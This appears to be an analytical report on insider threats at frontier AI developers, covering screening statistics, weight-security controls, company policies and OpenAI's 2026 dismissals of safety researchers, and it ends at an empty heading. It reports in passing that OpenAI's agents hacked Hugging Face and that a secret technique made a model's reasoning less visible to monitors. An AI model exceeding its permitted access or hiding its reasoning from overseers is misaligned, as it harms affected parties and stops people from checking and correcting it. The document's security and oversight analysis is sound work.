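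Synthetic insiders are also likely to be too easy to catch. Their creators script their behaviour, and a model trained on some of the scripted thefts may just learn to recognise the script. If researchers put some days of one insider's activity in the training data and the rest in the test data, the model may do well by recognising that individual. Simulated innocent staff probably behave too regularly as well. Real researchers at an AI developer start new projects, work through the night before a launch and move very large files for legitimate reasons.

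A trial at a real company would be more convincing, especially if the security team let some employees attempt prearranged thefts without telling the analysts. It would still only measure how well screening detects employees pretending to be thieves. The false alarm rate would be more trustworthy, because it would be based on staff who really were innocent.

### Checking people at the right moment

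A mediocre test is more useful at times when theft is more likely. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of staff with access to the most sensitive data when they resign or lose their jobs, and reports that this simple control has caught numerous breaches.

By Bayes' rule, a warning sign is more likely to identify a real thief in a group where thieves are more common. Imagine that a company has 5,000 staff and five thieves, four of whom will steal data shortly before leaving. If 500 people leave in a year, including those four, about one leaver in 125 is a thief, compared with one employee in 1,000 overall. A leaver who shows a warning sign that multiplies the odds of being a thief by five then has about a 4% chance of being one, about eight times the chance for someone flagged by the same sign in a sweep of the entire company. The company also has to investigate far fewer people.

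Ding would have been a good candidate for such a review, since he downloaded the stolen files less than two weeks before he resigned. These reviews are much less effective against a spy who intends to stay for years. Useful triggers for reviewing such a person might be a move to a team with access to model weights or an undisclosed job offer. Because no schedule of checks will catch everyone, a developer also has to limit what any one employee can take.

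### Screening by nationality

The ban on Chinese nationals that Jacob Coxon expects would be a screening test, with nationality in place of a polygraph result.

If an organisation had 10,000 staff, ten of them spies, and 38% came from China, as in MacroPolo's figures for top AI researchers in the United States, it would have 3,800 staff from China. Under the assumption most favourable to a ban on staff from China, that all ten spies came from there, the ban would remove them along with 3,790 innocent people. One in 380 of those removed would be a spy, a worse ratio than the one in 201 from the polygraph that the National Research Council rejected.

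This follows from the size of the group. A trait shared by 38% of staff cannot make someone more than about 2.6 times as likely to be a spy as the average employee, because 1 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 2.6. If eight of the ten spies come from China, which is a more plausible assumption, the figure falls to about 2.1, and a ban would leave two spies in their jobs. These calculations treat everyone from China as a Chinese national, but some will have become US citizens, and a ban would miss them.

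Stricter vetting can be justified without a ban. Commercial checks miss relatives whom a foreign state could threaten, and PERSEREC's research on American spies gives some support for examining foreign ties more closely. Its 2008 report found that offenders since 1990 were more likely to be naturalised citizens than earlier offenders were. A single theft could do so much damage that a developer might reasonably accept many unnecessary interviews to prevent it.

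But the same study found that 65% of American spies were native born, according to Secrecy News. Screening only people born abroad would have missed most of them. The study shows that US citizenship doesn't guarantee loyalty, but because it covers only citizens, it can't show how their risk compares with that of foreign nationals.

Intelligence services could also get around a nationality ban by using someone with a different passport. This would be easier with planted spies than with recruited ones, because the service chooses planted spies in advance and, once it knows the rule, can pick people the rule allows. A nationality check would not have stopped Anthony Levandowski from taking Google's self-driving car files.

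A company that hired from this pool of researchers but excluded everyone from China would lose more than a third of it, and some of the people it turned away might take their knowledge to Chinese competitors. Others whom the rule did not exclude could leave for fear of being suspected. The National Research Council warned of both kinds of loss among polygraphed staff, who may leave because they failed or because they fear failing.

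Singling out Chinese staff for polygraphs could make the test less accurate. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others believe guilty, may react in ways that look deceptive. Innocent Chinese employees might then fail more often than their innocent colleagues, and managers could mistake the difference for confirmation of their suspicions.

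US law limits how far a company can screen by nationality on its own. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and immigration law restricts discrimination by citizenship status. Both have exceptions, such as for jobs that require a government security clearance, but a developer that decided by itself to stop hiring Chinese engineers would have trouble qualifying for them. Government clearance requirements for certain posts would strengthen the developer's legal position, but they would not make nationality a more accurate way to identify insiders.

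Vetting would be fairer, and probably more effective, if it asked everyone with the same access about specific ties, such as a close relative whom a foreign security service could threaten, an undisclosed payment from abroad, or regular contact with a foreign official. Each of these is much rarer than a nationality shared by 38% of researchers, so it can raise the odds that someone is a spy by more, provided that spies have it more often than their colleagues do. *AI Security Priorities* sensibly treats such vetting as a joint task for companies and governments, since a company usually cannot find out by itself whether an applicant's old friend works for an intelligence service.

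## Security controls for model weights and secrets

The simplest way to limit what a disloyal employee can do alone is to give fewer people access. Stronger controls require a second person's approval, or let staff use the weights without being able to copy them.

### Fewer people and fewer copies

RAND suggests limiting access to model weights at Security Level 3 (SL3), the first of its levels to cover insiders. No more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits output. No more than 50 should be able to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to copy them. Permissions should expire unless renewed.

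If each employee has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a malicious insider, a group of 1,000 people with access has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a group of 20 has a 2% chance. Restricting access to 20 people would probably reduce the risk by less than this, because an intelligence service would concentrate on those 20.

Limiting how many people can access model weights achieves little if those people can make extra copies, because a thief needs only the least protected copy. RAND therefore recommends that developers keep weights in a few centrally managed places.

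These controls burden researchers most. Popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, gives its user full access to the weights, so it doesn't meet RAND's requirements. A developer that withdrew this software without replacing it would be better protected against theft but might learn less about whether its models are safe.

### Compartments

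Compartments limit each employee to the secrets their own project needs. They are more useful than access caps for protecting training methods and product plans, which far more people have to know about, but they also prevent engineers from fixing mistakes in code they aren't allowed to see. OpenAI calls its version "information tenting". According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, only staff formally "read in" to a project may discuss it, and the system has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

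A Reuters investigation, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, describes much looser internal access at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that it stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models.

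Both accounts could be true if the tents cover the most important projects and leave the rest open. But the open part has become riskier because AI agents can now sift through a repository whose density may once have deterred intruders. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If that allegation is true, it is a good reason to restrict an internal assistant to documents the user has permission to open.

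Compartments do nothing about a disloyal member of the project itself.

### A second person's approval

Two-party authorisation requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how this works for model weights. An employee who needs access authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason, and waits for someone else to approve the request. The permission expires automatically.

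RAND applies the same rule to changes in sensitive code. It recommends requiring several approvals for a full copy of the weights, including one from a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. At SL4, it also recommends waiting at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect, so that other staff have time to see them and object.

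A rule like this could have stopped the February edit to Grok's instructions, but someone got around xAI's review process to make the May edit. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the second approval, even through an emergency override. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks in May 2025, which suggests its controls still had some.

A second approval is weak if the approver is a friend of the requester. Choosing the approver at random from another team would help. Approval is also weak if the approver is too busy to read the request. This gets worse as requests multiply, so it makes sense to require a second approval only for a small number of dangerous actions. To keep engineers working quickly, Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes, which saves time but means relying partly on a model instead of a colleague.

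### Using weights without copying them

Most people who work with weights don't need to read them. RAND's SL3 recommendations include three ways to let staff do their jobs without giving them a file they could take away:

- A fixed service accepts a narrow kind of input and returns a narrow kind of output. For ordinary use, this is text in and text out. For fine-tuning, it can return the numbers researchers need to adjust the model's behaviour without showing them the weights.
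- A sealed environment lets approved researchers run any code they like on the weights, but strictly limits how much data comes out.
- An isolated network lets engineers work freely in a room with no outside connection, and guards make sure that no electronic devices enter or leave.

The fixed service requires the least trust but is the least useful for research, because researchers can run only the experiments its designers foresaw. The isolated room allows almost any experiment but is expensive and hard to provide for hundreds of people.

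None of the three prevents misuse of the model itself. An employee who wants help with a cyberattack can ask for it through a text interface. Someone authorised to fine-tune a model could also use an interface that reveals no weights to train it to behave badly. Preventing that requires reviewing the training data and the resulting model.

Anthropic has been testing the isolated approach. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) records that in May the company postponed the first phase of a small prototype from 15 May to 30 September to free staff for more general security work. The company also doubted that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years. In October, its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) reported that it had built the prototype, mainly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and that it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.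 It had not focused on the matching physical security, so the prototype is better evidence of how isolation affects productivity than of how well it would stop a thief.

### Confidential computing

Encrypted weights are unreadable on a disk, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them before using them. An administrator with enough control over the machine might then be able to read them. Confidential computing confines decryption to a protected area of the chip, where the decryption key is created and which it never leaves. The protected area runs only code that someone has audited and digitally signed, and that code may release only the model's answers.

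If the technology works, the company no longer has to trust its system administrators or its cloud provider's staff with the weights, but it still has to trust the code's auditors and the chip's manufacturer. The technology also does not prevent an authorised user from asking the model for something harmful.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that developers should adopt confidential computing, although in mid-2024 the GPU versions were not ready for production and lacked protection against physical attacks. Participants in *AI Security Priorities* ranked its adoption fourth in importance in 2026 and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither was among their six most cost-effective priorities. Confidential computing seems better suited to a finished model than to research, because researchers change their code constantly and each new version would need an audit.

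In February 2026, Anthropic's list of candidate projects included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. In April it announced two other projects, the isolated network and a way to check that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. The check could reveal that someone had swapped or altered a model after training, but it would not detect a loyalty that an insider had trained into the approved weights.

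### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It takes advantage of the size of model weights. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 terabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could move all of it in 14 minutes. Under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, the same transfer would take 1,050 days.

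The cap slows theft enough for someone to notice it. Fourteen minutes may pass before anyone reads an alert, but a thief would have to avoid detection every day for almost three years.

RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size, because a compressed or partial copy might still work well. The last column of the table applies this reduction.

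| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1.05 terabytes | Time for a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 14 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,050 days | 105 days |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (RAND's example for sealed environments at SL3) | 100 years | 10 years |

A cap of 1 gigabyte a day would let about 35% of this model out in a year, making it roughly seven times looser than RAND's SL4 example. RAND also suggests quotas for individual researchers, such as 1 gigabyte a month each for up to 50 accounts. If all 50 reached their quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, more than half of this model, so the developer would have to limit the total as well.

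RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because models are used in different ways. A researcher who reads results on a screen needs very little data, but a popular chatbot sends out far more. RAND's SL4 limit covers every connection to the protected system, and for this model the limit of 5% a year is 52.5 gigabytes. If a chatbot sent 500 words a day to each of 10 million people, at about six bytes a word, it would send out 30 gigabytes a day and use up the year's allowance in less than two days.

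In May 2025, Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary". It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult, but gave no figures. It said the work had already been useful because engineers had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

### A page of text and an hour of talk

The same cap is useless for protecting small secrets. A page describing a training method takes up about 3 kilobytes, which an insider could send out in about a quarter of a second at 1 gigabyte a day. To delay that page by a month, the developer would have to lower the cap to 100 bytes a day, roughly one sentence, and nobody could work under that limit.

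An hour of speech at ordinary quality is about 29 megabytes, so the daily cap would allow almost 35 hours of recorded meetings to leave. An insider who uses their own recorder may never send the audio over the company's network, in which case the cap doesn't apply. RAND similarly notes that a model's architecture can leave "in the mind of an engineer".

A developer could adopt two-party approval for access to weights, copy-resistant interfaces and confidential computing, and still lose most of what prosecutors accuse Alfozan of recording. Dividing work into compartments protects these secrets better, because fewer people know each method or attend each meeting.

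### Monitoring, buildings and departures

Data-loss monitoring records who opened, copied or sent what, and alerts analysts to unusual transfers. It disrupts research less than most of the controls above, but analysts may discover a theft only after the data have gone. The logs also need protection from the people whose activity they record. RAND recommends logs that can be added to but never edited, with hardware enforcing this at SL4.

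By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". This might catch sabotage that would not trigger a transfer alarm, such as a strange change to training data. Like other behavioural detection, it would produce false alarms, and the records would themselves be a valuable target.

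Decoys should produce fewer false alarms. A security team can place a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to use, and treat any attempt to open it as suspicious. Anthropic uses decoys, but RAND notes that many experts consider them ineffective. Colleagues may be a better source of warnings. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, though some of the warning signs may have become obvious only in hindsight.

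Physical controls address threats that digital controls miss. At SL3, RAND suggests searching premises for unauthorised devices about once a month. At SL4, it recommends using guards and electronic systems to prevent anyone, alone or in a pair, from reaching the machines that hold the weights without further approval. It also recommends banning phones and laptops nearby. Most of these recommendations concern data centres, but executive meeting rooms need similar searches to protect secrets that people discuss there. Even with monthly searches, a recorder could remain in place for weeks.

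Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners on parts of its offices by July 2025. The scanners would keep out a stranger, but not necessarily an employee such as Alfozan. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI now also uses turnstiles and sets different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. At Meta, staff from outside the Superintelligence Lab cannot enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, but these restrictions do not protect against people who work in the lab.

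When someone leaves, the employer should end their access immediately, recover its devices and review what they recently copied. Ending access can come too late, as it did with Linwei Ding, who had already downloaded the stolen files when Google locked his laptop. Permissions that expire automatically help because nobody has to remember to cancel them.

An exit procedure can't recover what a person knows, and rivals often hire each other's staff. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that departing employees took confidential files to new jobs, and xAI has made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Searching company logs can help establish whether someone took a file, but it is much less useful for establishing whether an engineer reused an idea.

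### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to withstand "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" and state-compromised ones. The first two terms are misleading because the policy in force in May 2025 defined them by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider was anyone who had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. A basic insider had no such access and could not request it. An ordinary engineer with no foreign backer and no special skill at deception would therefore count as sophisticated, and be excluded from the standard, if her job let her ask for access.

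Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 promise to protect against insiders explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it activated ASL-3, and called the change a minor revision. The revision removed the most dangerous group from the promise just as the promise took effect. Narrowing a claim is better than making a false one, and two-party control still makes theft harder for the excluded staff. But a reader who saw only the words "protected against insiders" would have been misled.

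Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, is more ambitious. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it calls for protection against insiders, recommends that the whole industry extend this up to the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. The company's risk report from the same month still placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, so SL4 is better read as an aim than as a description of its defences. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One, due by 1 July 2027, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

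Anthropic says it does not yet defend against insiders with access to model weights. RAND's SL3 includes defense against such insiders, which makes it hard to accept the claim in attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* that frontier companies are broadly at that level.

Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but it gives the complete version to all its full-time employees. That may help hundreds of people work towards the same goals, but a malicious employee could also use it to learn about weaknesses the company intends to fix.

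### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI told Reuters that its security programme protects against "insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states". The statement covers every kind of attacker but doesn't specify how capable an insider OpenAI expects to stop, so an outsider would struggle to show that the company had fallen short.

In 2025, OpenAI dismissed some members of the team that guards against insider risk, as Zafar reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. The company confirmed this and said it was adapting to a wider set of threats. But in August 2026, an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. If that is right, it is a large commitment and suggests that OpenAI thought it had a lot to fix. Former employees told Reuters that they had raised concerns since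 before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Five people gave Reuters broadly similar accounts, and the company's later restrictions on sensitive work are consistent with their criticism, though former staff may have grievances.

The Ding case is still the best-known evidence about Google's controls, but it is several years old. The closed building reported at Meta is a single security measure, and the report doesn't amount to a commitment by the company to withstand any particular insider.

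### Who checks

Of these companies, Anthropic describes outside checks in the most detail. Outside auditors examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and, according to Anthropic, suggested important improvements. The company also holds several general security certifications and hires outside testers to attack its systems. In May 2025, 5.2% of its staff worked in security or related roles. This is just above the 5% that RAND suggests for the security team at SL3, although RAND's figure may not include related roles.

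An audit of a system's design can find missing controls, but it can't establish that employees consistently follow the rules. RAND recommends a more demanding test, in which an elite outside team receives employee credentials, the system's design and its code, and tries to reach the weights as an insider would. A developer could publish whether the team succeeded and how long it took without revealing the team's method. This would tell readers much more than the number of controls installed. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with unusual access to its models and internal information, but it has not yet published its proposal for how governments should support them, which is due on 15 December 2026.

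Officials have some access that the public lacks. The AI Office receives descriptions of developers' security controls under the EU's Code of Practice. These descriptions, like certificates, are weaker evidence than tests, but staff could use them to ask which insiders a developer excludes and how many exceptions it allows to its two-party rule. Incident reports under California's SB 53 can expose a failed control, but only after the harm has occurred.

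### Training staff and hiring former spies

A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint describes how OpenAI prepares its staff for approaches by spies. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. Trainers also warn about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and people who use romance to get close to a target. They tell staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

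This training interferes very little with research and covers the secrets that egress limits miss. It should help most with careless employees and those an outsider is trying to recruit. RAND points out that a spy can pretend to represent a cause the employee already supports, so training should not assume that the person asking will seem hostile. A planted insider will take the same course and learn what colleagues have been told to report.

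Companies have also been hiring former counter-intelligence staff. *Help wanted*, a Reuters report of 12 November 2026 carried by The Straits Times, gives typical salaries of $200,000 to $500,000. It cites the research firm Revelio Labs, which considers counter-intelligence hiring new at frontier developers. Anthropic's advisers include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to Constantin, while Anthropic has recruited from intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent almost 24 years at the FBI.

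Such people know how foreign services recruit, which an ordinary computer security team may not. Anthropic has a specific use for that knowledge, since it told US regulators before its stock market listing in November that people using false identities had been trying to get jobs there. The appointments are evidence of spending and concern, but it will take years to learn whether they reduce theft. Experts have told reporters that demand is growing, but several of them work for recruiters or security firms, which profit from that demand.

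Former spies will also have limited power over the people with the widest access. Kathy Lavinder, a recruiter of security staff, told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto" over what executives do. RAND's SL4 recommendations would give the security team authority to refuse compromises that other parts of the company want. If every engineer needs a second approval but the chief executive can skip it, the company places the most trust in the person subordinates would find hardest to challenge.

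## Dismissals, leaks and whistleblowing

Rules that stop employees from giving secrets to a rival can also stop them from warning people about a dangerous model. Suppose a researcher finds that a new model hides some of what it is doing. Showing the evidence to a regulator may prevent harm with little damage to the developer, while sending a competitor a description of how the model works gives away a trade secret without warning anyone who could be harmed. Disclosure is easier to justify when the recipient can do something about the danger, the material contains only the technical detail needed for the warning, and no safer route would have worked.

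Sometimes the information a company wants to keep secret is itself the safety concern. For example, a design that makes a model more capable but hides its reasoning is commercially valuable, and it is hard to explain the concern without describing the design. A dispute over designs like this preceded OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and staff can read it to check for misbehaviour. In summer 2026, people at several AI companies discussed designs for models that would reason for longer while writing less down, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

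Mikita Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build such models. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. OpenAI had let METR's staff and a contractor work in its offices for six days to study how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

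On 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about a secret technique that made the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security investigators asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones. The investigators saw that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face investigation. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny being the source.

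About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. It confirmed the dismissals on 1 October.

### What each side says

In its fullest statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It alleged a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had described, and denied that the firings were linked to their safety concerns. It also told NPR that each had violated policy more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

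The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The table combines the letter with their later remarks to reporters.

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the sole reason |
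| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He had authorisation, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the sole reason |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, and IT did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

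OpenAI has not published what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which written rule they broke. If Wang's access was acceptable, it is unclear what she did wrong. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised this with them. Sharing that memo might be the further breach OpenAI has in mind, or it might never have happened. METR knows what Korbak told it, but declined to comment to NPR. The disappearing messages may be permanently lost, in which case neither side can use them as proof.

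OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal reason for silence. But Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three with any specific concerns, which it could do privately. The researchers' accounts are more detailed than OpenAI's and easier to disprove. For example, OpenAI should have records showing whether Wang asked for her access to end. Its comment about her access is at least consistent with her story.

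But OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of public criticism. In September, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, as The Standard reports. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the development of frontier AI. OpenAI probably doesn't dismiss people simply for raising concerns. Still, the three were also seeking limits on model designs and wider access for auditors, which could hurt the company more than a critical post.

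Both explanations could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that managers would have overlooked in less troublesome colleagues. It would help most to know what happened to the other employees investigators questioned, and whether anyone who used Signal in the same way kept their job.

### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Pavel Izmailov had also worked on that team before moving to reasoning research. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* mentions an internal investigation but reports that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. OpenAI had been advertising for an "insider risk investigator" since at least mid-January, according to Futurism's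 *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*.

Aschenbrenner disputes that he leaked anything important. He says he shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relays his claims that he had redacted the document and that the part OpenAI called confidential was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028. He believes he was really fired for a memo warning the board that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Far less is public about Izmailov's case.

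Aschenbrenner at least knew which act he had to defend. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that this detail made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, that is unfortunate, because an accusation without details is harder to answer.

The similarities between the two episodes suggest that OpenAI targets critics, but they don't prove it. Safety researchers consult outsiders more than most engineers do, so even a fair rule against unapproved sharing would catch them more often.

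### What whistleblower law protects

Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, which leaves a gap for AI because a dangerous decision may be legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

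California and the EU have since gone further, and Congress is considering a bill.

| Law | Who is protected | For telling whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another such employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers |
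| EU whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | An internal channel or a public authority such as the AI Office; the public only under certain conditions | Breaches of the AI Act that the person has reasonable grounds to believe are real |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with authority to act | Security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger |

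None of these clearly protects an employee who shares secrets with an outside evaluator such as METR. In the EU, a person can go public if, for example, they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if they reported the breach and nobody acted in time. The directive works through the national laws of member states, so a researcher in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but would probably struggle to use EU law to get her job back if she were fired for it.

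SB 53 might still help the dismissed researchers because it covers complaints to managers. Korbak says he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. It is uncertain whether a worry about future model designs is "specific" enough to qualify. But a lawsuit that reached these questions would probably reveal many of the missing facts.

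A 2016 federal law also gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover reports of dangers that involve no suspected violation.

The federal AI bill dates from May 2025 and was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bill has support in both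 parties, so the change in control won't necessarily hurt its chances, but Grassley will no longer set the agenda of the committee he chairs.

### How security rules can silence warnings

Insider-threat programmes watch for staff who resent their managers, contact outsiders privately or open files they do not need. A worried safety researcher might do all three. If the rules are also vague, cautious employees will avoid raising even concerns they are allowed to raise. Speaking up mostly benefits other people, while the employee risks dismissal. If dismissal would mean losing $2 million, roughly what Kokotajlo risked, and the employee sees a 5% chance of it, the expected loss is $100,000.

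Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on AI risks (Fortune, 2024). These accounts are plausible, but all come from people in conflict with the company. The silence of current staff is weak evidence either way, since they might be afraid or might think the dismissals were fair. An anonymous survey by an outside body would be better evidence.

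Silencing staff can also make theft easier. Aschenbrenner says his memo was about foreign spies, and a company that frightens employees out of giving such warnings will be slower to find weaknesses in its defences.

Even so, pressure for strict programmes may grow. S. 5601, a Senate bill introduced in September 2026, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report their vetting and insider-threat measures and recertify them at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Suppliers would also have 72 hours to report anything posing an acute national security risk. A company under that deadline would have more reason to treat an employee's unexplained contact with an outsider as a possible incident.

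### Why companies treat a leak as possible espionage

When a security team finds deleted messages from an employee to an outsider, it cannot see her motive. A spy would also claim to be concerned about safety, and a foreign intelligence service could set up a fake safety group to collect secrets from idealistic staff. OpenAI had particular reason to be nervous because its staff found the recorder in the Alfozan case the same week it announced the dismissals. Even if the recipient is honest, the leak creates another copy of the secret, perhaps on a phone with far weaker protection than the company's systems. If a rival then reads details of a model's design, the company cannot undo the disclosure.

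This argument is strong for technical designs but weaker for evidence that a model has done something dangerous, because a rival can seldom use such evidence to build anything. It also justifies only a quick response, such as suspending someone's access, which a company can do in minutes and reverse if the suspicion proves wrong. A dismissal is much less urgent and much harder to reverse. The researchers say OpenAI never gave them its reasons in writing. The need for speed would not explain this, since about a week passed between OpenAI's inspection of the phones and the dismissals.

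### Channels that keep the secret in trusted hands

A protected channel lets an employee describe a danger in full to someone the company or the law has approved. OpenAI pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to offer an anonymous internal process, with monthly updates for the person who made the report and regular reports to directors.

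This suits security teams because the secret stays with a known recipient. It is less useful to employees if the recipient ignores the warning or cannot understand it. Balesni says he took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive, so he already had a way to reach the top of the company. But an agreement among competitors requires talking to people at other organisations, which employees cannot do through an internal hotline.

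### Outside assessors inside the company

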